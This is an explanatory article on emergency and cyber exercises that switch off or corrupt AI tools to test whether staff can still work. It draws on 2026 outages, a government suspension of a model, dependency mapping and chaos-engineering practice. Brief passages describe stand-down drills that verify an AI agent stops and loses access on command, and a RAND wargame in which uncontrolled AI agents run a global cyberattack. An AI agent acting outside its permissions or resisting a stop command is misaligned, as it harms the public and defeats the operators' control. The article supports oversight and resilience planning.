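# Crisis exercises that withdraw AI tools to test fallback capacity

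## What these exercises are

Crisis exercises that withdraw AI tools are rehearsals in which organisers take AI help away from participants, or introduce errors into it, to find out how much of the work people can still do. They have drawn interest because emergency managers, network defenders and control-room operators have begun to use AI systems to summarise reports, sort alerts and draft decisions, and those systems can fail during the crisis they are being used to manage.

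An exercise might simulate an ice storm in a state emergency operations centre, where officials coordinate disaster response. Hospitals, shelters, utilities and road crews send in some 200 reports an hour, and every half hour an AI system condenses them into a one-page summary for the officers on duty. Partway through the exercise, the organisers switch the system off. Someone now has to read the reports as they arrive, decide which ones matter, and brief the director in time for a decision on where to send generators.

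The scenario is fictional, but centres of this kind are starting to use AI. Coil (2026) reports in *State officials forecast future of data, A.I. in aiding in disaster responses* that Tennessee's operations centre brought together officials from several state departments during Winter Storm Fern to process incoming data and allocate resources, and that the state is now incorporating AI into its emergency responses. The software company Juvare advertises that the AI assistant in WebEOC, its platform for running emergency operations, can answer questions about a centre's data, aggregate large amounts of it and produce reports. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has written a report to help emergency managers use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, before, during and after disasters.

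*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations and found that sophisticated AI is not yet widespread in the field. Those who use AI mostly use language models for research, note taking, translation, pulling information together and planning incident response. Some use a model approved by their employer, and others use personal accounts. One state official uses an internal model to prepare requests for a federal disaster declaration in hours instead of days. If that model becomes unavailable and nobody has maintained the older method, preparing a request will take days again at best.

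### The basic terms

The organisers of the ice-storm exercise want to measure the centre's *fallback capacity*, which is the amount and quality of essential work an organisation can still do when its AI tools are missing or cannot be trusted. Measuring only the amount would be misleading. A team that gets through only 60 of the 200 reports an hour but identifies the hospital whose generator is failing has kept more of its capacity than a team that skims all 200 and misses it.

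Switching off the summariser is an *inject*, an event or message that organisers introduce during an exercise to force a response. A *withdrawal inject* makes an AI tool unavailable, slower or rationed. In a *false-output inject*, the tool keeps running but organisers plant errors in its output. For example, the summary might arrive on time but place the failing hospital in the wrong county. The last two labels are not established terms, but exercise designers can readily use both kinds of inject.

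*Exercise control* means the staff who run the exercise, release the injects and can stop it; some cyber exercises call them the white team. In larger exercises they work from a master scenario events list, a timeline of the injects and expected responses. The *after-action report* is the written account of what the exercise showed and what the organisation should correct. Small agencies often struggle to make these corrections. One county manager said in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops that she would use an extra full-time post to design exercises and follow up on their lessons.

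### Types of exercise

Emergency managers, software engineers and network defenders each have their own kinds of exercise and their own names for them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) separates exercises that people talk through from exercises in which they act, and its *Exercise Descriptions* sets out the usual formats of each kind. The *game day* comes from software engineering and is closely related to *chaos engineering*, which tests a system by introducing controlled failures and comparing its behaviour with a stated prediction. *Live-fire* exercises are used in cyber defence, and a well-known one is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia organises. The table applies the example of the summariser outage to each format.

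| Format | What participants do | How the loss of the AI summariser would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response to a scenario without operating real systems | A facilitator announces that the summariser is down, and players describe what they would do |
| Drill | Practise one function in one organisation | Two officers write the three o'clock briefing by hand from a stack of reports |
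| Functional exercise | Manage several functions in real time, usually with simulated movement of people and equipment | Exercise control cuts the summariser during play while new reports keep coming |
| Full-scale exercise | Respond across several agencies, with people and equipment in the field | The same cut, with real crews waiting for instructions |
| Game day | Cause a real or simulated failure in a scheduled session and watch how systems and staff respond | Engineers block the centre's connection to its AI supplier |
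| Live-fire cyber exercise | Protect working simulated networks (the blue team) against real-time attacks by opponents (the red team) | The red team disables or corrupts the tool that defenders use to sort alerts |

An exercise's format limits what it can prove. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the tabletop as an informal, stress-free discussion with no equipment or resources deployed. CISA's template allows four hours of play, and the agency advises letting players make decisions without time pressure. Such a discussion can reveal that nobody has the authority to order a return to paper, or that the written procedure assumes the summary exists, but not whether four tired people can read 200 reports an hour. When a player says "we would go back to doing it manually", the exercise has tested only whether a plan exists.

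Drills and functional exercises come closer to measuring capacity than tabletop exercises do, because participants have to produce the briefing. They also need more preparation. FEMA advises that a drill needs clearly defined procedures and people trained in them, so a centre with no written manual method has to devise one first. A tabletop exercise is a sensible way to discover that the method is missing.

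### Why crisis responders are a special case

The main difficulty for crisis responders is that the event they must manage may also disable or corrupt the AI they use to manage it. An ice storm that brings down power lines can also cut an emergency centre's internet connection. An attacker inside a state's networks may reach the databases that an AI summariser draws on. Damaged sensors can keep sending readings, and a model that accepts them will produce a fluent but false account of the situation. Responders also have less time than most offices, where an AI outage is usually unrelated to the work it interrupts. A law firm whose drafting assistant fails, for example, can often wait a day.

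The centre therefore cannot use yearly reliability figures to judge how likely it is to lose the tool during a crisis. A service that runs for 99.9 per cent of the year is down for about nine hours. Those hours will rarely coincide with a disaster if they fall at random, but all nine may fall within one if disasters cause the outages.

Some officials hope to use AI in emergencies that could also disable it. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that panellists at a Washington conference in November 2026 described how AI could help government maintain essential services if an attack or accident compromises the electrical grid. AI may well help, but data centres and telephone networks also run on electricity, so such plans need to cover the hours when the AI and the grid are both down.

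Manual work also needs people, and many agencies have none to spare. A survey cited by Greenberg and Anderson found that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer. Agencies can also lose AI tools for non-technical reasons. In early 2026, the US Indo-Pacific Command had AI throughout its headquarters when the President directed federal agencies to stop using tools from one supplier, Anthropic (Defense One, 2026).

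### Four tests that are easy to confuse

An organisation can truthfully claim to have tested for AI failure after doing any of several quite different things.

The centre's engineers may have tested whether the AI service recovers. They break the connection to the model and time how long the system takes to restart or switch to a substitute. At best, the backup takes over within seconds and the duty officers notice nothing. That is good engineering, but the centre learns nothing about what the officers would do if the backup failed too.

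An organisation's security staff may have tested whether an AI agent stops when ordered to. An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, for instance by placing orders or changing settings. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this test a stand-down drill, in which the organisation checks that the agent can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything, and repeats the check with agents working as a team. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a version for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, withdraws its permission halfway through, and then verifies independently that queued actions stopped, credentials no longer work and any delegated tasks have ended. These drills test control over the agent.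 A test of fallback capacity would start once the agent had stopped, when, for example, nobody was reordering supplies for shelters.

Trainers may have tested whether people notice wrong AI output, which is the purpose of false-output injects and of the reliance drills that researchers have begun to design. Emergency managers in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops feared that staff without guidance and training, particularly the less experienced, would miss errors in a model's output and base recommendations on them.

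Or exercise control may have tested whether people can carry on without AI, by withdrawing the tool and watching the work.

Exercises in fallback capacity test people's ability to notice wrong AI output and to carry on without AI. Each ability is of limited use without the other. Officers who suspect that an AI summary is wrong but cannot write their own have nothing to replace it with, and those who can write a good summary by hand will not do so while they believe the false one.

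Exercises in which AI is the attacker test how officials would handle hostile AI, but not whether they could prepare their options without AI tools of their own. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack.

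### Override, fallback and the case for practising

*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, published in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian in September 2026, contains one of the more explicit proposals for such exercises. It recommends that a control room that normally relies heavily on AI occasionally run with part of it unavailable, so that operators learn which decisions slow down, which actions need additional approval and which operations they have to suspend.

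The proposal rests on a distinction between human override, which is a person's ability to stop or overrule the machine, and operational fallback, which is the organisation's ability to perform its essential mission afterwards. Rules on AI often require human oversight, and an off switch in the ice-storm centre would help satisfy them, but it would not ensure that anyone could write the next briefing. If operators no longer practise the task, if the other channels of information have gone, or if every procedure depends on automated analysis, switching off the AI leaves the organisation without the AI's capability or the one it replaced.

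The article derives a planning standard from this, called the "Minimum Decision Capability". It is the smallest combination of people, information, communications and procedures that an organisation needs to keep making essential decisions safely when advanced digital help is missing or untrusted. An exercise lets an organisation compare its actual fallback capacity with this minimum.

The article also treats the loss of AI as a matter of degree. As confidence in a system falls, it would first lose permission to execute decisions, and then its recommendations would become advisory only. After that, operators would receive the underlying information without AI interpretation, and finally they would move to manual or alternative procedures. A suggested joint exercise between South Africa and the United Arab Emirates would test this at an AI-supported infrastructure operation. One trusted data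 source becomes unreliable, communications slow down, sensors conflict, and a cyber incident forces staff to isolate part of the network. At the end, organisers tell the operators that the AI still works but they can no longer assume its recommendations are reliable. Observers would record how quickly the organisation reduces the system's authority, who can do so, whether essential operations continue, and how long people can sustain them. They would also examine what evidence the organisation requires before it trusts the AI again, since repairing a data feed should not automatically restore the system's old permissions.

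That last stage is easier than it looks because operators are told that the AI is unreliable. In a real incident, they may have to find that out themselves. A harder version would corrupt the AI's output without telling them, making the final stage a false-output inject.

Greenberg and Anderson asked experts what matters most in deciding whether to adopt an AI product and ranked 14 criteria by how often the experts named them. Reliability came twelfth, well behind performance, cost and user support. Under reliability, they list a question for buyers to consider: "If technology goes down, can my organization continue its functions?" A buyer can answer it with an opinion, which an exercise would test.

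Most such exercises are still proposals. No after-action report of a national exercise built around withdrawing AI appears to be public, and most of the direct evidence comes from analogues: game days in software companies, drills in which staff work without their other digital systems, and national cyber exercises such as Cyber Storm in the United States. These analogues need to be used with care, because skill at recovering from one kind of loss may not carry over to another. A hospital ward that practises with paper charts has lost access to its records, while the officers in the ice-storm centre have lost a tool that read and ranked reports for them.

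## Which AI failures to simulate

Different AI failures require different responses from participants. If the ice-storm centre's summariser slows down, the duty officers must decide which reports to put through it. If it stops, they must read the reports themselves. If the security team suspects that an intruder has tampered with it, the officers must stop using it until the investigation ends, even though it still works. Organisers who write only "the AI goes down" in their events list have not yet decided which of these responses they are testing.

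For each failure, planners have to decide how much warning participants get, what they can still use and how long the loss lasts. The table gives these settings for five failures, based mostly on events in 2026. The failures are listed roughly from mildest to most severe, although losing every provider for three hours can do less harm than losing one essential model for three weeks.

| Failure | Warning | Duration | What stays available |
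|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or rationed service | None for a fault; days or weeks for a shrinking budget, if someone watches it | Hours for a fault; weeks or months for a budget | The same tool, for fewer tasks |
| Loss of one provider | None | Under an hour to about seven hours | Other providers, unless they share infrastructure with the first |
| Loss of several providers at once | None | Two to four hours | Any provider that escaped, and models on the organisation's own hardware |
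| Suspension by a vendor or government | Usually none | Weeks, or for good | Other vendors, and sometimes the same vendor's older models |
| Suspected compromise | None, and the tampering may have begun long before the alarm | Until someone shows that the system is safe | A tool that runs but that staff may not use |

### Slow or rationed service

Staff may take longer to recognise a slow service than one that has stopped working. OpenAI (2026) described a fault on 2 June that lasted a little over two hours. Some requests took longer than normal to produce any text, and some ChatGPT users could not log in. Codex, the company's coding tool, wrongly rejected other requests with the standard web error for "too many requests", which might well have led customers to look for a problem in their own usage. Organisers can create similar doubt by delaying each summary for ten minutes without explanation.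 They can then time how long the officers wait before starting one by hand.

Rationing sets in more slowly and can last much longer. According to IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* (2026), the Army's chief information officer announced in May that staff could use unlimited tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers meter AI use. By mid-June the shared pool was empty and officials had brought back limits. They did not know whether they could refill it after 1 October. The article relies on an internal email and an unnamed employee, and the Army did not respond to requests for comment, so the details are less certain than those of an outage that a provider has documented.

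A disaster makes rationing more likely because staff feed much more text into their tools. Each Army employee initially received at least 200,000 tokens a month. Suppose each report reaching the ice-storm centre is 500 tokens long, or about 300 words, and the supplier charges for text that the model reads. At 200 reports an hour, the summariser would use 100,000 tokens an hour, and a monthly allowance of 200,000 tokens would last two hours. A real centre would buy more, but if it based its budget on an ordinary month, it could still run out on the first day of a storm. Exercise control can simulate this by allowing the team six more summaries before midnight and letting the officers choose when to use them.

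### Loss of one provider

Most outages affect one company or one model. On 21 July 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 had a fault that Anthropic resolved about 48 minutes after first posting a notice (*Elevated errors across Fable 5*, 2026). Two days later, some OpenAI users had trouble for nearly seven hours, from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traced the fault to an infrastructure supplier whose routine network maintenance had spread to the wrong equipment. Service began to recover at 11:16 a.m., but the errors returned when the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic started dropping legitimate requests.

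A different fault came back in much the same way on 25 July. Engineers undid a faulty configuration change before 3 a.m., but an automated system reapplied it an hour and a half later (OpenAI, 2026). Exercise control can simulate this kind of false recovery by restoring the summariser, waiting until the officers have put away their handwritten notes, and then removing the tool again. A team that stopped keeping its own record when the tool came back will have to fill the gap in its notes.

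Disruption to AI services appears to have become more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, analyzed US user complaints about four major AI apps. Across the apps, Ookla counted six days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted if a service drew more than ten times its median daily complaints. User growth could account for part of the rise, since more users send more complaints about the same fault.

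### Loss of several providers at once

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, reported that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three companies' chatbots to fail together. Anthropic's main incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, and OpenAI logged its own at 14:58, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. xAI's trouble with Grok began at about 13:30, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that it was fixed at 17:05. The three incidents therefore overlapped for about an hour and a quarter. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no outage.

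Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves the notices that Anthropic posted during its part of the outage, and exercise control could base its own on them. Fifteen minutes after the first notice, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause. It then listed the affected models, which included both older ones and the newest. By 15:25 all but two had recovered, and the company deployed a fix about 40 minutes later. A director who hears "we have identified the cause" may expect the tool back within minutes, but that morning it would have taken more than two hours. Participants should receive the first notice some time after the tool fails, since Notebookcheck found that complaints on Downdetector rose before the official entries appeared.

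### Suspension by a vendor or government

A government can cut off access to a model that is working normally. On 12 June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which it had launched that month, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

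The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Even an American emergency centre with no foreign staff would have lost the model.

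Officials lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (RANE, 2026), Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. An organisation that had written its procedures around the original Fable 5 would have needed to check them again.

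Customers could still use Opus 4.8 throughout the June suspension. In the September outage, Opus 4.8 failed along with the newer models and was one of the last two to recover. A plan to fall back on the same company's previous model would therefore have worked in June but not in September. It would also fail under an order that covers a whole supplier, such as the President's direction to federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's tools.

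Vendors can also disappear. Los Angeles's school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024, and by July its maker, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was offline. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* argues from this case that buyers should check whether a supplier can keep delivering its service as well as whether it is secure.

Members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would make ordered shutdowns more likely. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from late July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. On 16 September an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act failed in the Senate, and on 24 September Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill with the same name. None of these had become law when ITPro published *Preparing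 for an AI ‘kill switch’*, which said it could be months before the President signed one. The timing of an order matters to exercise planners because a government would be most likely to issue one during an emergency that AI had caused or worsened, when responders would be busy with the consequences.

### Suspected compromise

Unlike an outage, suspected tampering requires staff to stop using a tool that still appears to work. In the ice-storm exercise, the security team might telephone at 2:40 p.m. to report that an intruder has had access to the summariser since the previous evening. The three o'clock summary arrives on time and looks normal. The officers have to write their own, decide which earlier summaries to check, and find out whether any crews are acting on them. Organisers do not need to plant errors for this inject, because staff have to stop using the tool on suspicion alone.

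After an ordinary outage, the provider announces a fix and work resumes, though even then Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, recommends checking that the outputs are within expectations. The loss has no clear end point when an attacker may have corrupted the system's data, because restoring the latest backup can bring the corruption back. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia argues in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that organisations then have to prove the restored version is the right one and safe to run. In an exercise, somebody should have to approve the restored version and explain the basis for doing so. If no participant has the authority or the evidence to approve it, the tool stays off for the rest of the exercise.

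### Mapping the dependencies

To find which of these failures would do the most damage, planners trace each essential task back to the systems it needs. They start with tasks rather than a list of AI products because staff may not think of the software they use as AI. For the ice-storm centre, the tasks would include the half-hourly briefing, requests for a federal disaster declaration and notices to shelters. Planners should also record how soon harm would follow if each task stopped.

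Beside each task, planners write down the AI that staff actually use for it. This should include shadow AI, meaning tools used without the organisation's approval. Some emergency managers rely on personal accounts, which will not appear in purchasing records, so planners have to ask staff about them. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if they do not expect punishment.

The next step is to identify the model behind each tool. Mondaq advises companies to review model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour. An alias is a general label, such as "latest", that a supplier can point at a new model at any time. Software that automatically adopted the newest Claude model could have moved to Fable 5 in June without the customer deciding to, then lost access to it days later.

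The cloud service, data centre and network behind the model are the hardest dependencies to trace. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, in addition to its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer cannot tell from that list which company's machines handle its requests. The arrangements also change. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports Elon Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Planners should ask the supplier which services it uses, record the date of the answer, and assume any unknown dependency is shared until they learn otherwise.

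Finally, planners look for AI hidden inside ordinary software. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that on 24 August 2026 users of Cursor, a program for writing code, had errors for more than three hours because of a fault at Anthropic, whose models Cursor offers. In an emergency centre, the hidden AI might be a translation button in the word processor or automatic transcription in the telephone system. Planners ask each software supplier which features call an outside model, and whether the rest of the product still works when the call fails.

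A map for the fictional centre might look like this:

| Task | AI that staff use | Model supplier | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly briefing | Main summariser | Provider A | Cloud X |
| Half-hourly briefing (backup) | Second summariser | Provider B | Cloud X |
| Disaster declaration requests | Internal assistant | Provider B | Cloud X |
| Shelter notices in Spanish | Translation button in the word processor | Provider A | Unknown |
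| Notes of calls from road crews | Transcription in the telephone system | Unknown | Unknown |

The briefing has two summarisers, but both run on Cloud X. If exercise control simulates a failure of Provider A, the officers can switch to the second summariser, and the exercise will test how well they switch. If it simulates a failure of Cloud X, they lose both summarisers and the assistant that prepares declaration requests, and they have to do the work themselves.

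### Why a second vendor may not help

The value of a second vendor depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, which is about 88 hours in a year of 8,760 hours. If their failures are independent, meaning that an outage at one makes an outage at the other no more likely, the two are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = 0.88 hours, or about 53 minutes a year.

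Now suppose that half of each provider's downtime comes from a single shared cause, such as a cloud service that both of them use, and that this cause always stops both. The shared cause alone takes both down for

0.005 × 8,760 hours = 43.8 hours a year.

The remaining outages occasionally overlap by chance, which adds about 13 minutes and brings the total to 44 hours. The second vendor has halved the time without AI, from 88 hours to 44, but a buyer who assumed the two vendors' outages were independent would have expected less than one hour. Even if the shared cause accounted for only a tenth of each vendor's downtime, both would be down at the same time for about nine and a half hours a year.

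Both calculations assume that every outage is total, that staff can switch at once, and that the working provider can absorb the extra demand. They also treat 1 per cent as typical, which is somewhat pessimistic by the companies' own figures, collected by Notebookcheck in early September. Over 90 days, OpenAI reported 99.64 per cent availability for ChatGPT and Anthropic 99.4 per cent for claude.ai, or roughly eight and 13 hours of downtime. If failures at those rates were independent, both services would be down together for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September alone, their incidents overlapped for more than an hour. The comparison is loose, because incident logs include periods when only some requests fail, and one morning's overlap is too little evidence to show how often the two companies' failures share a cause.

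It is not clear that the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages that day came from a failure in shared infrastructure. SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that SpaceX did not name them. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson spoke only of an "infrastructure issue". OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro also relays a theory from users on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Nobody has confirmed this, but a surge like that could cause companies to fail together even if they share no equipment.

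A customer who relies on switching providers is stuck in any of these cases (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*). Even when the second provider is working, the switch may be less smooth than the calculation assumes. Yu told ITPro that, as far as he knows, users cannot carry their login or conversation state over to another company's model. Officers who had spent the morning giving the summariser local knowledge would have to supply it again. A second remote provider is no help if the storm has cut the centre's internet connection.

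### How long the loss should last

Two hours is a realistic length for a technical outage, and it tests the changeover to manual working. The officers have to notice that the summariser has failed, decide who can order the change, find the procedure and produce the next briefing. They begin with a recent AI summary that is still mostly accurate, and they can postpone anything that is not urgent. The team has to produce four briefings, one every half hour. If it can read 60 of the 200 reports arriving each hour, it ends with 280 unread, which the summariser can clear when it returns. The team might cope only because one capable officer remembers the old method.

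A 72-hour loss is much longer than the technical outages described above and much shorter than the Fable 5 suspension. It tests whether the organisation can keep going. That officer has to sleep, so other people need to know the method, and each shift has to brief the next accurately without an AI summary. The last good summary soon becomes useless. Staff also have to do work they could put off for an afternoon, including the declaration request that the assistant used to prepare in hours. At the same reading rate, more than 10,000 reports would be unread by the end, so the centre would have to find more readers, ask for fewer reports or decide which kinds to ignore. An agency with one full-time employee cannot staff three days of this alone, and the exercise would show whether neighbouring agencies could lend people who know the work.

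Few organisations can afford to run a 72-hour exercise without a break. Exercise control can instead run the first two hours, skip to hour 30 with a fresh shift that has only the previous shift's notes, then skip to the final hours. This tests the handover and the backlog at a fraction of the cost, though it cannot reproduce three days of fatigue. Planners should not tell participants how long the simulated outage will last. Officers who know that the tool will return at five o'clock can let work pile up until then, but in a real outage they would have to decide when to stop waiting and call in more people without knowing the end time.

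## Taking AI tools away: game days and offline drills

After planners choose a failure to simulate, they have to cause it without harming anyone who depends on the work. Software companies have done this to their own systems for more than twenty years, and military units and hospitals have rehearsed working without their computers. These exercises took away servers, networks and records, but most of the method for an inject that withdraws AI tools comes from them.

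### How a chaos experiment works

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Chaos Engineering* with an example from Netflix, where they worked. Netflix's bookmark service records where each viewer stopped watching a film. The engineers want to know whether people could still watch films if the service failed.

They begin by choosing a measure of normal performance, which they call the steady state. Netflix counts how many videos viewers start each second. The count rises and falls predictably over the day, so engineers can tell when something is wrong. Unlike processor load, it also reflects what customers want from the service.

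Next, the engineers write down their prediction that the number of videos started per second will stay about the same. Without bookmarks, viewers would have to find their place by hand, but they should still be able to watch.

They then cause the failure for a few people. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that picks 1 per cent of users at random and makes all their requests to the bookmark service fail. Another random 1 per cent form a control group, whose requests work as usual. Because users are assigned at random, a large difference in video starts between the two groups almost certainly comes from the missing service.

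The platform stops the experiment early if customers suffer too much. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, too old for this purpose, so the platform used a separate count that arrived every second. The team also had to loosen the limit on errors substantially, because errors are so rare that a single faulty television that kept retrying could make a harmless experiment look like a serious failure.

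If the two groups differ, the engineers repair the weakness and run the experiment again; otherwise, they have more reason to trust the system. Netflix's automated experiments found several faulty settings and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* (last updated in 2019) strongly recommends experimenting on live systems, because a system's behaviour depends on its environment and traffic. The engineering magazine ACM Queue adds that failing to recover has no consequences in a test copy, so engineers can make assumptions about recovery without noticing. Live experiments may be the hardest part of chaos engineering to adopt. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review, found that fewer sources covered them than covered defining normal performance or making a prediction.

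### From GameDay to Chaos Monkey

The earliest of these programmes tested people as well as machines. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, created GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. He told staff months ahead that they might lose a whole data centre, but not which one or exactly when, and his team then cut the power to a real one. Sometimes the outage also disabled the monitoring tools that staff would have used to detect it. For one exercise, Robbins scripted a fire minute by minute, and his team posed as facilities workers and phoned operations staff with updates.

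Google's reliability engineers founded a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it began with role-playing exercises and grew into an annual event that ran round the clock for three or four days. By the 72nd hour participants were visibly exhausted. The organisers wanted this, because in a real emergency people may not be able to hand over their work at the end of a shift.

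*Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google, describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers took down a data centre, and some teams tried to move their services onto their desk workstations. This failed because the organisers also disconnected the headquarters. The outage had also broken the login system in ways many people had not anticipated, which locked most teams out of those workstations anyway. Since nobody could work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

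Several of the problems had little to do with software. A system for approving internal business requests moved to another site successfully, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers. Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first drill only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the conference on hold, and everyone else heard hold music.

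The organisers also simulated a long power cut at a data centre. Staff there had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff did not know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's servers at random during the working day. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to practise for changing one at night on a motorway. By 2017 the program ran continuously on weekdays, and engineers rehearsed the loss of an entire region's data centres once a month. *The Antifragile Organization*, an account of the programme at Netflix, contrasts these routine failures with game days, which it compares to fire drills. Netflix wanted failure to become so routine that a real one would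 pass unnoticed.

That aim suits software that can recover by itself. If the bookmark service fails, the film starts from the beginning and no employee has to do anything. In an exercise on fallback capacity, employees have to take over the failed tool's work, so GameDay and DiRT are better models than Chaos Monkey. Netflix's precautions are still useful, particularly its small samples and preset limits.

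Exercises that withdraw a person are the closest model for withdrawing an AI tool. Rensin (2019), in *Chaos Engineering for People Systems*, describes several that he ran as an engineering director at Google. In one, a team randomly picks a member each week to stay in the office but answer no work questions that day. The rest of the team finds out what only that person knew. Holidays do not test this, because people write handover notes before they leave. In a harder version, a fifth of the team spends five working days waiting at least an hour before answering anything. Rensin warned that a team trying this for the first time would be lucky to last two days.

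People ask an AI assistant small questions all day, as they did the missing colleague, and few of them keep a list of what they ask. A manager who wants to know what a team relies on the assistant for may learn more from one day without it than from a survey.

### Planning a withdrawal inject

The organisers of the ice-storm exercise could adapt the method as follows. The numbers are illustrations, not recommended standards.

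| Step | In the ice-storm exercise |
|---|---|
| Define normal performance | Record, over several shifts with the summariser, what share of urgent reports reach the director within 30 minutes |
| Predict | Write down that at least eight in ten will still do so with the summariser off for two hours |
| Cause a limited failure | Cut the summariser for one of two duty teams |
| Compare | Give both teams the same simulated reports, and compare what each tells the director |
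| Stop at a preset limit | Restore the tool if a real emergency begins or a briefing is more than 20 minutes late |
| Repair and repeat | Correct what went wrong, then run the same inject with another shift |

The comparison is much weaker than Netflix's, because two duty teams are not two random samples of a large population. One team may simply be better, so the organisers should run the exercise twice with fresh reports and swap the teams' roles. Chance also affects the results. If a team normally passes on nine in ten urgent reports and is equally likely to miss any of them, then in an exercise with ten urgent reports it would pass on seven or fewer about 7 per cent of the time, even with the summariser working. One exercise of this size could therefore reveal a collapse in performance but not a modest decline.

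A stop limit can also be too strict. The same team would miss at least one of the ten urgent reports about 65 per cent of the time, so a rule that ended play at the first miss would stop most exercises early even if the summariser had never gone down. Organisers can tolerate misses only when the reports are simulated. If they use real reports, they need some other way to protect the public.

Organisers should use the map of dependencies to decide what to block, because cutting the main summariser may leave several other AI tools running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI exists on phones, on laptops and across networks, and that anyone who wanted to shut it down would first have to find it all. She was discussing government kill switches, but an exercise has the same problem on a smaller scale. Before the exercise begins, a controller should try each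 tool from an officer's desk, because some products switch automatically to another model when the first one fails, which would leave officers with a working tool.

The method of blocking determines what participants see. If exercise control suspends the officers' accounts, they get an immediate refusal. If it blocks the network connection, they may watch a page load for several minutes before giving up. The 2019 paper by Basiri and colleagues shows why this matters. Their tool made one service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. But the experiment had not simulated what happened in a real incident, when the service's machines vanished from the directory that other software used to find them.

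Google usually gave staff three or four months' notice that an exercise would fall within a particular week or month, but not the exact time. This seems a good compromise for the first exercise that withdraws AI tools. The notice gives people a reason to find or write the manual procedure, which is useful in itself, and hiding the start time keeps them from finishing all the difficult work that morning before the tools are withdrawn. The result will still overstate how well the centre would cope with a real outage, which would come without notice. Later exercises can give less notice.

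Participants must also be able to tell the exercise from a real emergency. In one DiRT exercise, Google took down a building that turned out to house its paging system, and alerts went undelivered until the organisers ended the test. Staff then received thousands of them at once and could not tell which were real. An emergency centre should mark every exercise message and give staff a telephone number they can call to check.

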